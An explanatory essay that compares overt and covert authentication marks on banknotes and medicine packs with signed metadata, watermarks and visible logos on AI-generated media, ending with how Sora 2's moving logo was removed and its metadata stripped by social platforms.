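# Combining visible and hidden marks to verify the origin of AI-generated media

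## Visible and hidden marks, and who can check them

An authentication mark is a sign that a maker adds to an item so that others can check where it came from. Central banks put such marks on banknotes, drug companies on medicine packs, and manufacturers on branded goods. They often combine visible marks, which a person can perceive without a tool, with hidden marks, which only an instrument or software can read. Companies that run generative AI models, which produce images, video, speech or text on request, now mark their output in much the same way. One generated video can carry a logo in the corner of the frame, a signed record of its origin in the file, and a signal in the pixels that viewers won't notice. Companies combine these layers in the hope that an attacker who defeats one will miss another.

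Whether that hope is sound depends on who can read each layer and what an attacker gains by removing or copying it. People who protect physical goods already had a vocabulary for tools and inspectors, and most of it applies to synthetic media, though their assumptions about attackers apply much less well.

### How makers of goods sort their marks

The trade calls a visible mark overt and a hidden one covert. The first edition of the ISO standard *Performance criteria for authentication solutions used to combat counterfeiting of material goods* (2012) defines an overt element as one that people can detect and verify with their own senses, using no aids except spectacles or a hearing aid. A covert element stays hidden until an informed person uses a tool to reveal it, or until a machine reads it. That edition treats forensic analysis as a method rather than a kind of mark, in which a skilled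 expert uses specialised equipment to confirm either an added mark or a property of the goods themselves.

Classifications have differed on whether "forensic" is a separate category. *The Role of Authentication Technologies in Combating Counterfeiting* (Lancaster, 2006) listed forensic devices as a separate class, along with a "semi-covert" class for features that a magnifying glass or a laser pointer reveals. In 2012, the ISO committee, which included Lancaster, kept only the overt and covert categories. The second edition of the standard, *Security and resilience* (ISO 22383, 2020), added a forensic category.

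ISO sorts marks by what an inspector needs to read them and by which people the maker has told about them. The inspector may need only the senses, a tool, or a laboratory. The 2012 edition also separates off-the-shelf tools, which anyone can buy, from purpose-built tools, which serve only one authentication system. An inspector can check a hologram on a carton by eye and an ultraviolet-responsive ink with a lamp from a shop. Checking a taggant, a chemical tracer in the product or its packaging, requires a detector that a supplier has built for it. In a laboratory, an expert can examine the hologram under a microscope and compare its diffraction pattern with a genuine one, as Lancaster described in IFSEC Insider's *ISO 12931* (2012).

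A perfume house might tell all its customers (the general audience) about the hologram, through advertisements and its website, and tell only customs officers (the restricted audience) about the taggant. Picard's *Key concepts of anti-counterfeiting* reproduces the grid from the 2012 edition. In the grid, the restricted audience has an entry under every kind of inspection, but the general audience has none under purpose-built tools or laboratories, presumably because the public has access to neither. Picard also clears up a common confusion by explaining that a printed pattern everybody can see still counts as covert if only a tool can interpret it.

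This trade-off is familiar in security. Anyone can check an overt mark, but a counterfeiter need only fool a hurried buyer, whereas a covert mark is harder to copy but few people ever check it. EUIPO, the European Union's intellectual property office, notes that chemical and physical markers are generally cheap to apply, but automatic readers can be expensive and on-the-spot checks are often impossible. Picard favours covert marks that an ordinary smartphone can read, though he is not a neutral judge, since he is technology chief of an authentication company. ISO promotes combining marks, saying that layers can make a solution more robust. Lancaster describes a combination in which officers check the goods during a warehouse raid and a laboratory later supplies proof that will stand up in court.

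### The marks on AI-generated media

The simplest mark on generated media is a visible label: a logo, a line of text or a spoken notice in the media itself.

Signed metadata is information about a file's origin and edits that software attaches to the file with a digital signature, a cryptographic code that fails verification if anyone alters the information. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. Engineers call the signed block a manifest, and its public name is Content Credentials.

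A watermark is a signal in the pixels, the sound or the choice of words that is too slight for people to notice. A program called a detector looks for it. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a picture or recording and tries to match in a database. Fingerprinting adds nothing to the media. A platform label is a notice that a website shows beside the media, often because the site's software has read a hidden mark. Most of these definitions follow *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA.

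ISO expressly left downloadable products out of the 2012 standard, so the places in the table below rest on analogy.

| Mark | Where it sits | What a checker needs | Who can check | Nearest ISO category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible label | In the picture, sound or text | Eyes or ears | Anyone | Overt |
| Signed metadata | Attached to the file, or in a database | Standard validation software | Anyone with the software | Covert, off-the-shelf tool |
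| Watermark | In the pixels, sound or words | The matching detector | Everyone or a chosen few, as the developer decides | Covert, purpose-built tool |
| Fingerprint | In a database; the media carry nothing extra | Matching software and access to the database | Usually the database's owner and partners | Covert, purpose-built tool |
| Platform label | On the website, beside the media | Eyes or ears | Visitors to the site | Overt to the visitor, but not part of the item |

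The forensic category also has a counterpart, though it is a practice rather than a mark: analysts can search a picture for accidental traces of how it was made. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, contrasts such clues, like the badly drawn hands common in early generated images, with a signal that the developer embeds on purpose. Young and colleagues would use fingerprints only for this kind of manual investigation, because unrelated files can produce matching codes and a person should review each apparent match.

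Signed metadata is hidden from the viewer, but it accompanies the picture rather than being part of it. Nobody can alter the metadata without leaving a trace, and a viewer can trust it as far as they trust whoever signed it. In ISO's vocabulary, the signature provides tamper evidence, which means it shows that someone has interfered with the item. It does not stop a person from saving the picture without the metadata, or a website from discarding the metadata when it processes an upload, and the picture looks the same afterward.

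A watermark is embedded in the pixels and goes wherever they go. For this reason, NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), an overview from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, suggests pairing a robust watermark with signed metadata, which has room for more detail. The watermark can also hold an identifier that leads software to a copy of the metadata in a database if the original is lost. Young and colleagues stress that valid metadata does not prove that the content is true.

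A platform label is a visible mark generated from a hidden one. The website's software finds a manifest or a watermark and displays a notice in plain words. In ISO's terms, the notice is the output of an authentication tool. Someone who downloads the picture does not get the label with it. The label can also be missing when the hidden mark is intact, because the platform does not look for the mark or chooses not to show what it finds.

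Software also fills an empty place in ISO's grid, that of a purpose-built tool available to the whole public. Someone has to build and ship a taggant detector, but a developer can put a watermark detector on a web page. Developers do not always want to make their detectors public. Young and colleagues distinguish private watermarks, which only a small group such as employees can read, from restricted ones, which trusted parties such as journalists and platforms are licensed to read, and public ones. Attackers can use an open detector to check whether their tampering has worked, and the Microsoft team wants extra safeguards before any company opens one. NIST also warns that in some schemes the detector needs a secret key, and anyone who obtained the key could potentially apply the mark.

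### Certifying and disclosing

Manufacturers put holograms on cartons to certify that the contents are genuine, whereas AI developers put watermarks in pictures to disclose that a machine made them. The techniques may be similar, but because the purposes differ, a missing watermark means something quite different from a missing hologram.

Every genuine carton should have its hologram, so a carton without one is suspect. Lancaster made the same point about hidden features, noting that a fake may look exactly like the real product but still be detectable because it lacks them. The counterfeiter therefore has to forge the mark, meaning put it on an item where it does not belong, and would gain little by peeling the hologram off a genuine bottle of perfume. ISO's definition of an attack is consistent with this, since its examples are attempts to imitate, produce or reproduce the authentication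 element and do not include removing it.

Someone who wants to pass off a generated picture as a photograph only needs to remove the mark, which takes no skill in imitation, because most photographs carry no mark either. Ordinary cropping or re-encoding can also destroy a mark without any attacker. NIST found in 2024 that people could easily edit out a small visible mark, sometimes by accident, and that researchers had consistently removed most kinds of watermark then in use.

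AI-generated media often has no mark to remove. Kherraz (2025), in *On-Device Watermarking*, argues that even if every major provider marked its output under an international agreement, individuals could still run their own models without marks, and small jurisdictions could use laxer rules to attract AI companies. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis that defends watermarks as the most robust way to trace generated content, concedes that they keep "honest people honest" and don't protect against people who add neither watermark nor metadata.

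A missing mark is much stronger evidence about a handbag than about a picture, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 handbags at a market are fake, that 99% of the genuine bags carry the maker's mark, and that 10% of the fakes carry a forged one. Then 9 genuine bags and 90 fakes have no mark, so an unmarked bag has a 91% chance of being fake. Now suppose that half of 1,000 pictures online are machine-made and that 40% of those still carry a readable mark. Then 300 generated pictures and 500 photographs have no readable mark. A missing mark lowers the probability that a picture is machine-made from 50% to 37.5%, which leaves its origin uncertain. A mark that is present is good evidence in both cases, as long as forgeries are rare.

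A detector that finds a mark that is not there also does a different kind of harm with AI watermarks, because it labels a real photograph as synthetic rather than passing a counterfeit handbag as genuine. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* calls for extremely low false positive rates, since platforms would check millions of items. At a rate of one error in 10,000, a site that checked ten million genuine photographs would wrongly flag a thousand of them.

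Marks meant to disclose AI generation can also be forged to make real media look AI-generated. For example, a politician's ally who wants to discredit a real recording can try to put an AI mark on it. Young and colleagues count this among "reversal attacks", which make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. Kherraz expects such forgeries to destroy public trust in watermarks even if detectors perform well otherwise. This is an untested prediction in a position paper, though a few well-publicised cases could plausibly do this damage. People can also remove or copy visible labels. Young and colleagues think these labels are useful mainly in settings without malice, where they help make disclosure a norm.

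Media can carry certifying marks as well as disclosing ones. NIST notes that the same methods can record that a picture came from an AI model or from a camera. Several recent devices, including the Leica M11-P, the Nikon Z6 III and Google's Pixel 10 phone, can attach C2PA metadata to the photographs they take. Like the hologram on the carton, this metadata certifies origin, so the main concern is that someone will forge it.

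For pictures and sound, Kherraz would put the effort into signing at capture instead of into AI watermarks. A chip in the camera would sign the image as soon as the sensor's signal becomes digital. Each device would have its own key, so the authorities could revoke a stolen key without discrediting every other camera. There is a precedent in Blu-ray, where player makers need a licence and device keys. There are also fewer hardware makers than AI models, and they are easier to regulate. Kherraz admits two serious difficulties. Almost everyone edits photographs before publishing them, and any edit breaks the match with the original signature. A unique key could also help a hostile government trace a journalist through earlier pictures, so Kherraz prefers to give each chip a set of keys from which it picks at random.

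The Microsoft study is stricter about hardware. Young and colleagues argue that a conventional camera without a connection cannot support high-confidence results unless it has a secure enclave, a protected area where it stores its keys and signs photographs. It will also be a long time before nearly all cameras sign their photographs, and until then an unsigned photograph is no more suspicious than an unmarked picture is today. Young and colleagues worry that people will dismiss authentic photographs because they lack a signature.

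### The comparison with counterfeit money

NIST applies the trade's terms "overt" and "covert" to digital watermarks and defines them much as ISO does. People can perceive overt watermarks directly but need a detector for covert ones. NIST treats metadata as a separate channel that accompanies the content, whereas ISO's broader definition of "covert" would include both covert watermarks and metadata.

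The philosopher Daniel Dennett compared AI systems that pass for human beings with counterfeit money in *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay for *The Atlantic*. He observed that counterfeit money is only a nuisance for most people, and proposed adapting a protection used on banknotes. His model was the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on many banknotes that photocopiers detect and do not copy. He argued that computer scientists could create almost indelible patterns for AI output, and that phones, computers and televisions would interrupt any fake message with a warning. This scheme uses a hidden mark to trigger a visible notice, and Dennett saw that it depended on the manufacturers' cooperation. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* also quotes his demand for "horrific penalties" for anyone who disables the marks.

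Dennett thought such a system would be too costly for almost anyone to defeat, including governments. But Young and colleagues expect advanced attackers such as states to be able to undermine signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, even in their best current forms. The banknote analogy also has a weakness that better engineering would not fix. A forged banknote without the rings lacks part of the genuine design, whereas a generated face stripped of its pattern is unmarked, just as real faces are.

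## Banknotes and medicine packs: where layered marks held and where they were copied

The €50 note carries the rings that Dennett took as his model, along with a hologram, a watermark, microscopic lettering and inks that respond to ultraviolet light. A Chinese drug manufacturer protected its malaria tablets with some of the same devices. Counterfeit euros are rare, but surveys in mainland South-East Asia in the early 2000s found that between a third and a half of the packs of this drug on sale were fake. The marks were similar enough that the difference in counterfeiting must lie partly in who checked them and how often.

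### Three levels on a €50 note

Printers and central banks grade security features by level. Reconnaissance International's *Level 1, 2, 3 and 4 security features* credits this scheme to the European Central Bank (ECB). Level one corresponds to ISO's overt marks. Levels two and three are covert marks, with level two for cash professionals and level three for central banks. Level four is laboratory examination.

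The current €50 note entered circulation in April 2017. For level one, the ECB's *Easy to check* (2016), a leaflet for the public, tells people to feel, look and tilt. They can feel the raised print. Against the light, they can see a portrait in the watermark, and a transparent window near the top of the hologram shows the face of Europa, a figure from Greek mythology, on both sides of the note. When the note is tilted, the "emerald number" turns from green to deep blue and a light effect moves up and down it, as RTÉ described when the note came out. These checks catch crude fakes at the moment of payment, when the recipient can still refuse the note, which matters because central banks do not reimburse counterfeits.

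Level two needs a tool or a machine. A magnifying glass reveals tiny text in the buildings on the front and the bridge on the back, according to the Bank of Finland Museum's *How do I recognise a genuine euro banknote?*. Training slides from the Banque centrale du Luxembourg show that the horizontal serial number appears red under an ultraviolet lamp. Sorting and deposit machines read ultraviolet, infrared and magnetic signals, so they catch notes that look right to a person but give the wrong signals. Timmermans, a counterfeiting specialist at the National Bank of Belgium, said in 2013 that private cash handlers and their machines detected over 95% of forged euro notes, though that figure can only cover forgeries that were eventually found.

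A shop's ultraviolet lamp is a weaker check than a sorting machine. *Banknote design for retailers and public* (de Heij, 2010), from the Dutch central bank, reports that counterfeiters target retailers and make ultraviolet features that look as good as those on a genuine euro note, or better. A retailer receives around 120 notes a day and has less than two seconds for each, so a convincing glow is usually enough for a counterfeit to be accepted. De Heij wanted central banks to replace the features that depend on ultraviolet lamps and magnifiers.

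Level three consists of features that central banks keep secret. They are generally rare chemicals or compounds that only the sensors in high-speed sorting machines can identify, and they are meant to catch fakes good enough to pass the private machines. In 2013 Timmermans knew of no euro counterfeit made to pass those machines, but he took the risk seriously. Central banks had to give machine makers more and more technical detail, which could leak, and counterfeiters could test their fakes on customer-operated machines. (Young and colleagues have the same worry about open watermark detectors.) If such a fake appeared, operators would have to stop recycling notes on the affected machines until the manufacturers had adapted them. That kind of update took several months after the new €5 note was launched in 2013.

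Level-three features would keep working in the meantime, but only on notes that return to a central bank, so they protect the currency more than the person who accepted the fake. Timmermans also says that they make central banks' checks "perfectly robust", but this is an issuer's judgement, and outsiders cannot test it while the features stay secret.

Authorities withdrew some 444,000 counterfeit euro notes in 2025, 20% fewer than in 2024, according to the ECB's *Number of counterfeit euro banknotes remains low in 2025* (2026). That is 14 for every million genuine notes in circulation, one of the lowest rates since the launch of the euro. Most counterfeits had no security features or only very poor imitations, so few counterfeiters seem to have tried to copy every feature. The figures don't separate the effect of the marks from that of policing, and they leave out fakes that nobody has noticed.

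### How well people spot a fake

The Dutch and German central banks tested the public level. In *Does banknote quality affect counterfeit detection?*, van der Horst, Eschelbach and colleagues (2016) gave each of 250 consumers and 261 cashiers 200 notes in five stacks of 40. Every set of 200 contained 20 counterfeits that had fooled somebody in real life. The participants knew that each stack held at least one counterfeit, and they could take as long as they liked.

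Consumers detected 79% of the counterfeits but also rejected 8.3% of the genuine notes. Cashiers detected 88% and rejected 4.8%. People were most suspicious of brand-new notes. Some checked the signature, which is not a security feature, and were confused to find that genuine notes carry the signatures of different ECB presidents.

These rates come from a test in which one note in ten was fake. If cashiers kept the same rates where 14 notes in a million are fake, they would catch 12 counterfeits per million notes and refuse about 48,000 genuine ones. No shop could work like that, so real cashiers have to be much less suspicious, and they presumably miss more fakes. *Finding counterfeited banknotes* (van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes, 2020) cites an experiment that measured this effect in another kind of search, where people missed targets over four times as often when 1% of displays contained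 one as when half did. *Strategic Eye Movements are Used to Support Object Authentication* reports a British experiment that came somewhat closer to ordinary conditions. In it, 26 adults looked at 35 £5 notes without touching them, and the first of the two fakes came only after 20 genuine notes. They rejected 65.4% of the fakes and 14.5% of the genuine notes.

The Dutch-German study also suggests that several marks work better than one. Participants who checked more features found more counterfeits, and the average detection rate rose from under 80% to almost 100%. Van der Horst and colleagues explain that good imitations of each feature exist, but counterfeiters usually do not combine them on one note. This is the best evidence here that layers help an ordinary checker, though it is a correlation. The researchers acknowledge that people who know many features may also be more experienced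 or more interested in the task.

Marks that appeal to different senses seem to add to each other as well. In the 2020 experiments, some members of the public judged notes on a screen, some handled them blindfolded, and some could both see and feel them. The researchers scored each group by sensitivity, written d′, which combines the share of fakes caught (hits) with the share of genuine notes wrongly rejected (false alarms):

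d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. A score of 0 means guessing, and 1.25 counts as reasonably good. The public scored about 0.6 to 1.0 with sight or touch alone. With both, they scored about 1.8 after roughly a second and 2.4 with up to ten seconds. Part of the gain may come from the set-up, since a picture on a screen cannot show features that change when a note is tilted. The groups that handled notes also had only 15 members each.

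People can spot a fake with one bad layer among good ones, but only if they take the time to look. In *Enhancing banknote authentication by guiding attention to security features*, van der Horst, Snell and Theeuwes (2021) pasted a single counterfeit hologram or emerald number into pictures of genuine notes and showed each picture for one second. The 422 participants scored only 0.39 on the unaltered design, barely better than guessing. A second group of 66 students, who could look as long as they wanted, scored 1.73.

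In the same experiment, participants read before each block of pictures that a third, half or two-thirds of the notes would be fake, although the true share was always half. When they were told to expect more fakes, they caught more of them but also rejected more genuine notes, and they got no better at telling the two apart.

### Counterfeit artesunate

In February 2005 a 23-year-old man with malaria went to a rural hospital in eastern Burma. The staff gave him artesunate, the usual treatment there, from packs labelled as made by Guilin Pharmaceutical in southern China. He died a few days later. *Manslaughter by Fake Artesunate in Asia* (Newton, McGready and colleagues, 2006) reported that the tablets contained about 10 mg of artesunate instead of 50 and that the pack carried a counterfeit hologram. The hospital had bought its stock in good faith, and all of it was fake.

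Guilin's packs had several layers of protection, and the best account of how they were copied is *A Collaborative Epidemiological Investigation into the Criminal Fake Artesunate Trade* (Newton, Fernández and colleagues, 2008). Doctors, chemists, pollen specialists and police examined 391 samples of artesunate collected in Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Burma and on the Thai border between 1999 and 2006, and found that 195 (49.9%) were counterfeit. All the fakes imitated Guilin's product, and 61% of the packs with Guilin's name were fake.

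Many of these samples came from shops that were easy to reach or from people who already had suspicions, so the figures are not estimates of the whole market. A random survey in Laos had even worse results, though the numbers were small. In *A stratified random survey of the proportion of poor quality oral artesunate*, mystery shoppers visited 180 medicine outlets in 2003. Only 25 sold artesunate tablets, and 22 of those sold counterfeits.

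Newton and colleagues sorted the fakes into 16 types by their holograms, including two types found after the main analysis. The earliest type had no hologram, and others had a shiny sticker instead. But the best copies reproduced hidden marks as well as the visible image.

| Mark on the genuine pack | How to check it | What the counterfeiters managed |
|---|---|---|
| Hologram | By eye | Imitations from crude stickers to close copies |
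| "Guilin Pharma" in microscopic letters | Magnifier | Present on the most sophisticated copies |
| Registration code "X-52" on the hologram | Ultraviolet lamp | Present on some copies, missing from a closely related one |
| Bar code on the box | Scanner | Same number as the genuine box; a scanner read it on all seven fakes tested |
| Batch number | The manufacturer's list | Nearly always valid in the eastern part of the region, mostly invalid in the western part |
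| Confidential features | Special knowledge | Some not copied |

The counterfeiters had therefore copied hidden marks that anyone can read with a shop-bought tool, as others had done with the euro's ultraviolet features. They had not copied some of the confidential features. Newton and colleagues suggest that these were too difficult or expensive to copy, or that the counterfeiters did not know about them. The study could not determine which explanation is right. The difference matters because once a mark's details leak, only the difficulty or expense of copying it can still protect it.

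Investigators identified the fakes from the packaging alone, without knowing the chemical results, by comparing them with genuine packs under a hand lens, a microscope and an ultraviolet lamp. Every pack they called counterfeit turned out to contain little or no artesunate. All the fake holograms had misaligned blocks in the outer ring. One type of blister pack spelled "Tablet" as "Tabtle", and a later batch lacked the full stop after "12 Tabs". These marks could have identified the fakes from the start, but the patients and rural hospitals who bought the drug had neither the equipment nor a reason to check such small details.

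The western and eastern trades also seem to have been good at copying different layers. In the west, 73% of the fake packs for which the study gives the type of label had actual holograms rather than stickers, but 73% of the batch numbers were invalid. In the east, only 11% had holograms, and nearly all the batch numbers were valid. A shopkeeper who routinely checked packs against both a genuine hologram and Guilin's list of batches would probably have stopped many fakes from both trades, but the investigators had to ask the company which numbers were real.

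Laboratory analysis revealed what the counterfeit tablets contained, which no mark on the packaging could. Analysts tested 51 counterfeits with mass spectrometry, which identifies chemicals by the mass of their molecules, and found paracetamol, old malaria drugs, antibiotics and metamizole, a painkiller banned in some countries because it can damage bone marrow. Six contained safrole, a carcinogen that is also a raw material for ecstasy. Some tablets contained small doses of artesunate or related compounds, which could help malaria parasites become resistant. These doses could also mislead the quick dye test that health workers used to screen tablets. Newton and colleagues suspect that some counterfeiters added artesunate for that purpose, which would mean they had adapted to a check on the drug itself.

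Minerals and pollen pointed to where the fakes came from. Many eastern tablets contained calcite, a calcium carbonate mineral, with an isotopic signature that matched high-temperature deposits such as those mined near China's border with Vietnam. Pollen from the walnut family and other temperate plants also suggested southern China. The evidence had limits, since pollen travels on the wind and might have come from an ingredient rather than the factory. INTERPOL nevertheless presented it to the Chinese authorities in March 2006. Police arrested two men over an alleged trade in 240,000 blister packs and seized 24,000 of the packs. Over roughly the same period, Guilin exported 272,000 genuine packs to Burma and Thailand.

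This forensic work was excellent, but it was too slow and too rarely available to protect buyers. Newton and colleagues counted fewer than ten public laboratories or research groups that could do the detailed chemistry, and only one laboratory in the Asia-Pacific region that could do the pollen analysis.

### A seal and a code for every pack

The bar code on a box of artesunate identified the product, and the batch number identified a production run. Many genuine packs shared both, so a counterfeiter could copy them from any pack and the repeats would not arouse suspicion. The European Union later closed this gap by giving each pack its own number.

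Commission Delegated Regulation 2016/161 sets out the detailed rules under the Falsified Medicines Directive of 2011 and has applied since February 2019. It requires two safety features on packs of most prescription medicines and a few others. One is an anti-tampering device, such as a seal or a glued flap, which shows whether somebody has opened the box. The other is a unique identifier in a square, machine-readable code. It contains a product code, a serial number of up to 20 characters, the batch number, the expiry date and, where a country requires one, a national number. The manufacturer generates the serial numbers with a randomising algorithm, and the chance of guessing a valid one must be below one in 10,000.

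Before a pack goes on sale, the manufacturer uploads the pack's identifier to a system of linked databases. Wholesalers check higher-risk packs, such as returns and packs that did not come directly from the manufacturer or its appointed distributors. At the pharmacy, the pharmacist inspects the seal and scans the code. If the database holds a matching active record, the pharmacist dispenses the medicine and the system marks the code as used. If not, the system raises an alert, and the pharmacist must withhold the pack and inform the authorities if there is reason to doubt it.

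Lancaster had already noted in 2006 that a code number on a product may need a connection to a central database. In the European system, that connection provides nearly all the security, because anyone with a printer can copy a code perfectly, whereas copying a hologram takes skill. A counterfeiter cannot copy the database record, which changes when a pharmacist dispenses the pack.

Suppose a counterfeiter buys one genuine pack and prints its code on 1,000 fakes. If pharmacists scan all 1,001 packs before dispensing them, the first one passes and the other 1,000 trigger alerts. To pass 1,000 fakes, the counterfeiter would need 1,000 valid, unused codes and would have to get each fake to a pharmacy before the genuine pack with the same code. An invented code fails on the first scan because it has no record.

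The database detects the duplication but does not show which pack is genuine. If a fake reaches the scanner first, a patient receives it and the genuine pack sets off the alarm later. Investigators then have to examine the packaging, check the supply records or run laboratory tests. Alerts can also have innocent causes, such as a missing upload or a pharmacist who scans the same pack twice, so the regulation lets a pharmacy reactivate a code within ten days if the pack has not gone to a patient and meets certain other conditions.

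The seal deals with a different attack, in which someone empties a genuine carton and fills it with worthless tablets. The code would still be valid, because it only connects the carton to the manufacturer. An intact seal connects the carton to its contents. A fake has to get past both, and a trick that works on one does little against the other because they fail in different ways.

The arrangement still depends on a pharmacist scanning the pack. Packs sold by street vendors or illegal websites are never checked against the database, and many of the outlets that sold fake artesunate would have been hard to connect to one. The method also relies on each pack being a single object that leaves the market once a patient has it. A digital picture can have a million legitimate copies, so finding its identifier a second time, whether in metadata or in a watermark that points to a database record,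 is not a sign of forgery.

### The conditions for success

Layered marks are easier to check when few organisations issue them. The euro area's central banks issue a handful of denominations to common designs, so a cashier can learn them all. Medicines are much more varied. In 2006, Newton and colleagues counted at least 11 brands of oral artesunate in sub-Saharan Africa alone. But having few issuers is not enough to stop counterfeiters. In South-East Asia, they concentrated on one manufacturer and succeeded, even though buyers could in principle have learned its hologram.

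The marks also have to cost more to reproduce than a counterfeiter can earn back. Central banks test this before they print. Central Banking's *To play the counterfeiter* reports that a research centre founded by eight central banks, based at the National Bank of Denmark, tested every feature of the Bank of England's new notes before the Bank approved the designs. The manufacturer of a cheap drug has less money for such testing, while a counterfeiter who sells hundreds of thousands of packs can spread the cost of a good hologram across them.

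A banknote's advantage over counterfeiters does not last. The features on Australia's polymer notes were difficult to replicate when the notes came out in 1992. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *The Next Generation Banknote Project* (2014) set out plans to replace the series while it still had only about 12 counterfeits per million notes.

A new banknote design helps only if the old one is withdrawn. When forged Dutch notes first appeared in 1836, the central bank ordered a new series with a different watermark, as de Heij recounts, and after the invention of photography it replaced the design altogether. In the euro area, by contrast, first-series €50 notes remain legal tender while central banks gradually withdraw them, as Coin World's *EU releases new €50 note in Europa series* explains. Until those notes are gone from circulation, a counterfeiter can imitate the older design, and a cashier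 cannot refuse a note merely because it lacks the newer portrait window.

Routine machine checks matter because people are poor at staying alert for something they almost never see. National central banks regularly test cash-handling machines with the most common counterfeits in circulation, and the ECB publishes a list of the machines that pass. A banknote also has many chances to be checked by such a machine, since it moves repeatedly between shops and banks. A pack of tablets goes to only one patient, and if nobody checks it before the patient takes them, it may not be examined until after a death, as happened in Burma. The European rule requires one machine check at the pharmacy counter, where it can still prevent harm.

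Finally, whoever checks an item has to know which mark should be there and what it looks like. Dutch surveys cited by van der Horst and colleagues in 2021 found that 69% of the public knew that euro notes have a watermark, but only 6% knew what it showed. A counterfeiter can exploit this half-knowledge with an inaccurate copy. The Vietnamese drug company Mekophar added a hologram to its artesunate in response to fakes. *Poor quality vital anti-malarials in Africa* reports that packs of "Mekophar" artesunate collected by investigators in Cameroon in 2007 contained a different malaria drug and had a hologram that looked nothing like the real one.

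## Sora 2: a moving logo and signed metadata on generated video

Like the hologram on a pack of malaria tablets, the logo on a Sora video was easy to see, but viewers had to know what it looked like and what it meant. Sora 2, OpenAI's video generator, turned a short typed description into a clip of about ten seconds with sound. OpenAI released it on 30 September 2025 with an app that worked much like TikTok. People downloaded the app a million times in five days, according to *OpenAI's Sora* (2025), Rubinson and Chomnalez's analysis for NewsGuard, which tracks disinformation.

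In its launch-day statement, *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI promised that every Sora video would carry C2PA metadata and, at least at launch, a visible logo. It also promised to maintain internal search tools that could trace a clip back to Sora by picture or sound "with high accuracy".

The search tools resemble fingerprinting, and only OpenAI could use them. The company did not explain how they worked or give an error rate. Its statement does not mention a watermark in the pixels (OpenAI later adopted SynthID, Google's hidden watermark). In theory, the logo would remain in the picture if a website discarded the metadata, and OpenAI might still use its search tools to trace a clip that had lost both.

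### Why the logo moved

Logos on video usually sit in a corner, but Sora's moved around the frame, as GBH's *Kiss reality goodbye* (2025) noted at the launch. OpenAI's statement gives no reason for the movement, and the company's spokesperson, Niko Felix, told Rubinson and Chomnalez only that the moving marks helped people recognise downloaded Sora videos. The most likely reason is that a moving logo is harder to crop out. An uploader can trim off a corner and lose little of the picture, but cropping out a logo that appears in several parts of the frame removes much of the scene.

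Motion is a weaker defence against software that erases the logo and repairs the picture. Eight years before Sora 2, *On the Effectiveness of Visible Watermarks* (Dekel, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2017) showed that software could remove the semi-transparent logos on stock photographs. Because a stock agency puts the same logo on all its pictures, the software could compare many of them, estimate the logo and its transparency, and recover the photographs underneath with high accuracy. An expert with editing tools might have needed several minutes to do this for each picture.

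*Making Visible Watermarks More Effective* (Dekel and Rubinstein, 2017) describes the team's search for defences. Randomly changing the logo's position from picture to picture did not stop the software, but slightly warping its shape each time made the software leave visible traces. Sora's logo relied on changes of position, which had already failed to protect photographs. The removers built in 2025 may have used a different method, and video may have made removal easier, since a moving logo uncovers in one frame what it hid in another.

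### Removed, missing and false logos

Tools for removing the logo appeared almost at once. 404 Media's *Sora 2 Watermark Removers Flood the Web* counted half a dozen websites that offered them, and the three that its reporters tried each removed the logo within seconds. Hany Farid, who studies manipulated images at the University of California, Berkeley, called this predictable because the same thing had happened within hours of earlier launches. Tutorials were on YouTube, Reddit and TikTok within a week, according to Axios' *Spot a Sora fake, while you still can*.

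Some logo-removal tools accidentally left traces. Rubinson and Chomnalez saw slight blurring where the logo had been, and Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos online, told Axios that viewers should look for a "spongy block". Few people scrolling through a feed will look for these traces, and Carrasco also said that some tools were nearly perfect, especially on simple videos.

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reported that OpenAI let subscribers to its "pro" plan download some videos without the logo, and that the version of Sora for software developers added neither the logo nor the metadata. The promise about every video therefore did not hold for everything the Sora model produced.

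People did not always recognize a video as AI-generated even when its logo was intact. Rubinson and Chomnalez identified three Sora clips that people shared as evidence that police had detained and pepper-sprayed Antifa protesters. The clips drew millions of views, and many users seemed to believe them despite the intact logos. Nothing in the word "Sora" indicates AI, so it works more like a brand name than a warning. The Dutch surveys found that people had similarly incomplete knowledge of the euro's watermark.

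Some people added the Sora logo to real footage. This takes little skill, because the logo is an ordinary image that anyone with video editing software can lay over a clip. A forger cannot produce OpenAI's signature, so the lack of signed metadata should have exposed these clips. But so many genuine Sora clips had lost their metadata that its absence proved very little.

Farid and Rachel Tobac, who runs SocialProof Security, told 404 Media that logos were still worth adding even though they were easy to remove. Tobac called a watermark "the bare minimum". She expected the marks to work against less persistent uploaders but not dedicated ones.

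### What happened to the metadata

The logo and the metadata may not have been on the same files. One user checked downloads from the Sora website on a Windows computer with C2PA's own tools. The tools found no metadata in clips with the logo, the only kind most people could download, but did find it in a clip that a subscriber to the $200-a-month plan had downloaded without the logo. This suggests that each download carried only one of the two marks, so an ordinary download would have neither once someone erased the logo.

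The test covered only one way of downloading, and the user's account includes no reply from OpenAI. However, the Washington Post confirmed that its clip contained the metadata, though it did not say whether the clip also had the logo. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes Sora videos as carrying both the logo and the metadata. The fault may have affected only some downloads.

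The Post's main test examined what happens when somebody uploads a clip. In October 2025, its reporters generated a video with Sora and checked that the metadata named OpenAI as the issuer and disclosed the use of generative AI. They then posted the video on eight large social platforms using the default settings.

- All eight platforms stripped the metadata, so nobody who saw or saved the clip there could inspect it.
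- Only YouTube disclosed anything. It put a notice in the video's description, which viewers have to open, and the notice called the clip altered or synthetic without mentioning AI.

One clip is not enough to estimate a failure rate, but its metadata was stripped all eight times, which suggests that this was normal treatment. Three of the companies responsible, Google, Meta and Microsoft (which owns LinkedIn), had helped to run the standard as members of C2PA's steering committee.

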